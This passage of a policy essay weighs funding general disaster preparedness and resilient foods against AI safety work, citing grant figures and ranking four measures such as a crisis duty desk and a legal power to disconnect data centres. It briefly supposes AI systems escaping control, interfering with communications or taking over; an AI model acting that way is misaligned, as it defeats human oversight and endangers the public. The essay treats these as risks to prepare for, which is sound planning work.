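Resilient foods are also a narrower goal than general preparedness, since most of their value comes from a few catastrophes that darken the sky. *Long-term Cost-effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021), the team's other study, is closer to the question because it examines plans for meeting basic needs without power or factories. Its result is weaker than the one for resilient foods, with 50% to 88% confidence that spending about $40 million on such plans does more good per dollar than spending on AGI safety.

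In the same study, Denkenberger and colleagues concluded that AGI safety is more important overall and should receive more money in total. This is consistent with their ratios, because an additional dollar can do more in a field with almost no funding than in a large one. They told the Unjournal reviewers that they meant to attract new money to resilient foods, not to take it from AI safety.

### Is resilience neglected?

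Founders Pledge argues more broadly that philanthropists have mostly funded work to keep unsafe AI out of use, so a donor can achieve more by helping society cope after a dangerous system is released.

This was a better argument before the OpenAI Foundation began making large grants. The Foundation is a charity that received a 26% stake in OpenAI when the company restructured in 2025. It gave away about $7.6 million in 2024, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026), but promised in March 2026 to invest at least $1 billion within the year. By December it had $167 billion in assets, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The promised $1 billion is about 0.6% of that.

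In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba describes the Foundation's resilience programme, which he leads. The programme begins with four areas: engineered pandemics, cyber security, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. Model safety is prevention, as the term is used here, and the work on young people has little to do with global catastrophes. The other two areas each address one type of hazard. None of the four covers food reserves, backup radio or general crisis management.

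Zaremba's essay didn't name the organisations receiving the first grants, and on 1 October the OpenAI Foundation website still linked to it as the programme's latest news. The Foundation has been more specific about health. In *Public Data for Health*, Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets and named some of the projects.

Public funds for independent AI safety research are much smaller than the Foundation's pledge. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* covers the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute created to support research on making AI systems do what people intend. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' joint body, runs another fund, described in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

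| Funding | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's pledge for AI resilience and health together | $25 billion, over an unstated period | Zaremba |
| The Foundation's first AI resilience grants | More than $130 million | Zaremba |
| OpenAI's help with cyber defence for essential services | $1 billion in subsidised tools, training and support | Reuters |
| Alignment Project | More than £27 million | Business Today |
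| AI Safety Fund | More than $10 million | Frontier Model Forum |
| Resilient foods, all spending up to 2022 | Less than $1 million | Denkenberger and colleagues |
| US government work against nuclear proliferation, 2021 | About $2 billion | Denkenberger and colleagues |

These figures aren't totals for each field. They leave out safety research inside AI companies, which Dickens thinks is substantial, and they mix pledges, grants and discounts on a company's own products. Still, AI resilience now has a very rich funder, while general preparedness has few donors.

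Donors looking for neglected work can also find it within AI safety. In a quick estimate, Dickens puts funding for work to get governments and companies to adopt safety measures at less than 10% of funding for research. He also cites an estimate, based on LinkedIn profiles, that AI governance has three times as many researchers as advocates.

### What can a small group add to government work?

Philanthropists neglect general preparedness, but governments don't. Britain's plan for flood defences alone is worth £4.2 billion, and a gift of £10 million would increase it by about 0.2%. Donors who care about existential risk can't do much by paying for more of what governments already buy.

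Small teams can do more by working on what governments leave out. The British risk assessment, for example, excludes highly unlikely extremes, and Denkenberger and colleagues note that disaster agencies such as FEMA don't focus on global catastrophes. A small team could write the missing scenarios, test whether a plan would work in them, or study a food source that no company has a commercial reason to prepare. Suppose a £1 million project persuaded ministers to redirect 1% of the flood budget, or £42 million, to backup power that also worked in other disasters. Most attempts to influence a budget fail, but even if only one in ten such projects succeeded, they would redirect more than £4 on average for every £1 spent.

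Founders Pledge's claim that resilience is more tractable than prevention is harder to accept. Prevention takes deep technical knowledge of AI, whereas governments already know how to build emergency systems. But knowing how to build these systems doesn't show how much they would reduce existential risk. A government can complete a warehouse on time without making any difference to an AI takeover. Britain's reforms since COVID-19 have also been slow, even though officials understood what they were building.

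A fair comparison would require knowing how much risk each million dollars removes, and nobody has good data on that for either kind of work. Preparedness is probably the better use of effort for quick measures, such as an emergency contact list, which a government can finish within months. Against AI systems that could overpower any society, only prevention would help.

### Who should do the work?

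People differ in what they would give up by moving between fields. Suppose an AI safety researcher could do 10 units of good a year in AI safety or 5 in general preparedness, and an emergency planner could do 1 in AI safety or 4 in preparedness. Together they produce 14 units if they stay where they are and 6 if they swap. The researcher is better at both jobs but, by the principle of comparative advantage, should still stay in AI safety, because moving would give up 10 units to gain 5.

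The actual numbers are unknown, but general preparedness can plausibly draw on more existing experts than work on AI risk can. Emergency management already has experienced planners, engineers and public health officials. For work on resilient foods, Denkenberger and colleagues suggest hiring biofuel specialists, who know how to turn plant fibre into sugar. Far fewer people can test an advanced AI system for dangerous behaviour or draft a law that an AI company couldn't easily evade.

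Forethought gives another reason for AI specialists to keep working on AI risk. It expects a shortage of skilled people rather than money if AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, because there would not be time to train enough new researchers. It thinks people with the right knowledge can probably do most to prevent an AI takeover by focusing on such short timelines. Funders may have more influence if automation comes around 2035, because there would be more time to start large projects.

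General preparedness also suits a funder better than an AI researcher because it takes years to build. A foundation can fund AI safety and backup power in the same year, but a researcher who spends three years learning emergency logistics gives up three years of AI work, possibly when that work matters most.

The choice is less clear for policy specialists. Someone who understands both AI and government could help a crisis centre prepare for an AI system that has escaped control, which few emergency planners could do alone. Dickens would point out that the same person could be briefing legislators or drafting AI laws, where he thinks people are especially scarce. A short assignment to a crisis centre would take little time from that work, but a permanent move into flood planning would leave almost none for it.

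### Choosing measures that count twice

People who want both kinds of work can look for general capacities that an AI crisis would also require. In the Foundation's biosecurity plans, for example, Zaremba favours protective equipment and indoor air cleaning that work against many diseases, whether natural or designed with AI.

A measure that reduces several risks can still do less good than work on AI risk alone. In the earlier worked example, a preparedness programme that also lowered the AI risk of 0.04 by 0.75% would have a total benefit of 0.0006. If the same money could pay for AI safety work that cut the AI risk by 2%, the benefit would be 0.0008. The preparedness programme would be better only if the AI safety work cut the AI risk by less than 1.5%.

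The overlap between general preparedness and work on AI risk is most valuable when someone else is already paying for the general preparedness. A government that holds a national exercise pays for staff, rooms and communications whatever the scenario. Adding an AI agent that interferes with those communications to the scenario costs only a little more. A donor could pay for that addition, and should compare only its cost and benefit with those of other AI work.

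### Ranking four measures

The table scores four measures from 1 to 3, where 3 is best, on usefulness in an AI crisis, speed, low cost and low risk of harm. Usefulness counts double. The scores are judgements based on the evidence so far.

| Measure | Use in an AI crisis (×2) | Build time | Cost | Downside | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty desk, named lead and exercises that include AI | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 13 |
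| Narrow legal power to disconnect data centres and networks | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| Backup power and manual operation for water and electricity | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Plans and pilot projects for resilient foods | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 9 |

The duty desk ranks first because a government could set it up within months for little money. The British proposal for a Chief Risk Officer and an independent institute, at £8.26 million, gives a rough idea of the cost. The desk scores only 2 for use in an AI crisis because Mengesha and colleagues found that coordination was needed in most of their scenarios but seldom changed the outcome.

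A legal power to disconnect systems could be decisive in an AI crisis and would also help officials isolate an ordinary cyberattack. Drafting the law is cheap, but the equipment may not be. The measure loses points because a leader could use it against opponents, and safeguards against that take time to negotiate. If usefulness in an AI crisis counted triple, the measure would tie with the duty desk at 15 points. Anyone who thinks AI accounts for nearly all existential risk could reasonably put it first.

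Backup power and manual operation would make a shutdown easier to order and could raise the takeover threshold, but they are expensive. OpenAI's $1 billion covers cyber tools, training and support, mainly in the United States, but not generators or fuel. Governments and utilities would have to pay for most of the backup power and manual operation, and they have ordinary reasons to do so.

Resilient foods rank last because an AI catastrophe probably wouldn't block the sun. They would rank first for nuclear winter, and early research on them is cheap enough that a donor could fund it without giving up much else.

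The two highest-ranked measures would take little of AI specialists' time. A few specialists could spend several weeks writing the exercise, listing whom officials should call, and explaining what a shutdown order would have to cover. They could then return to their own work while the emergency planners ran the system.
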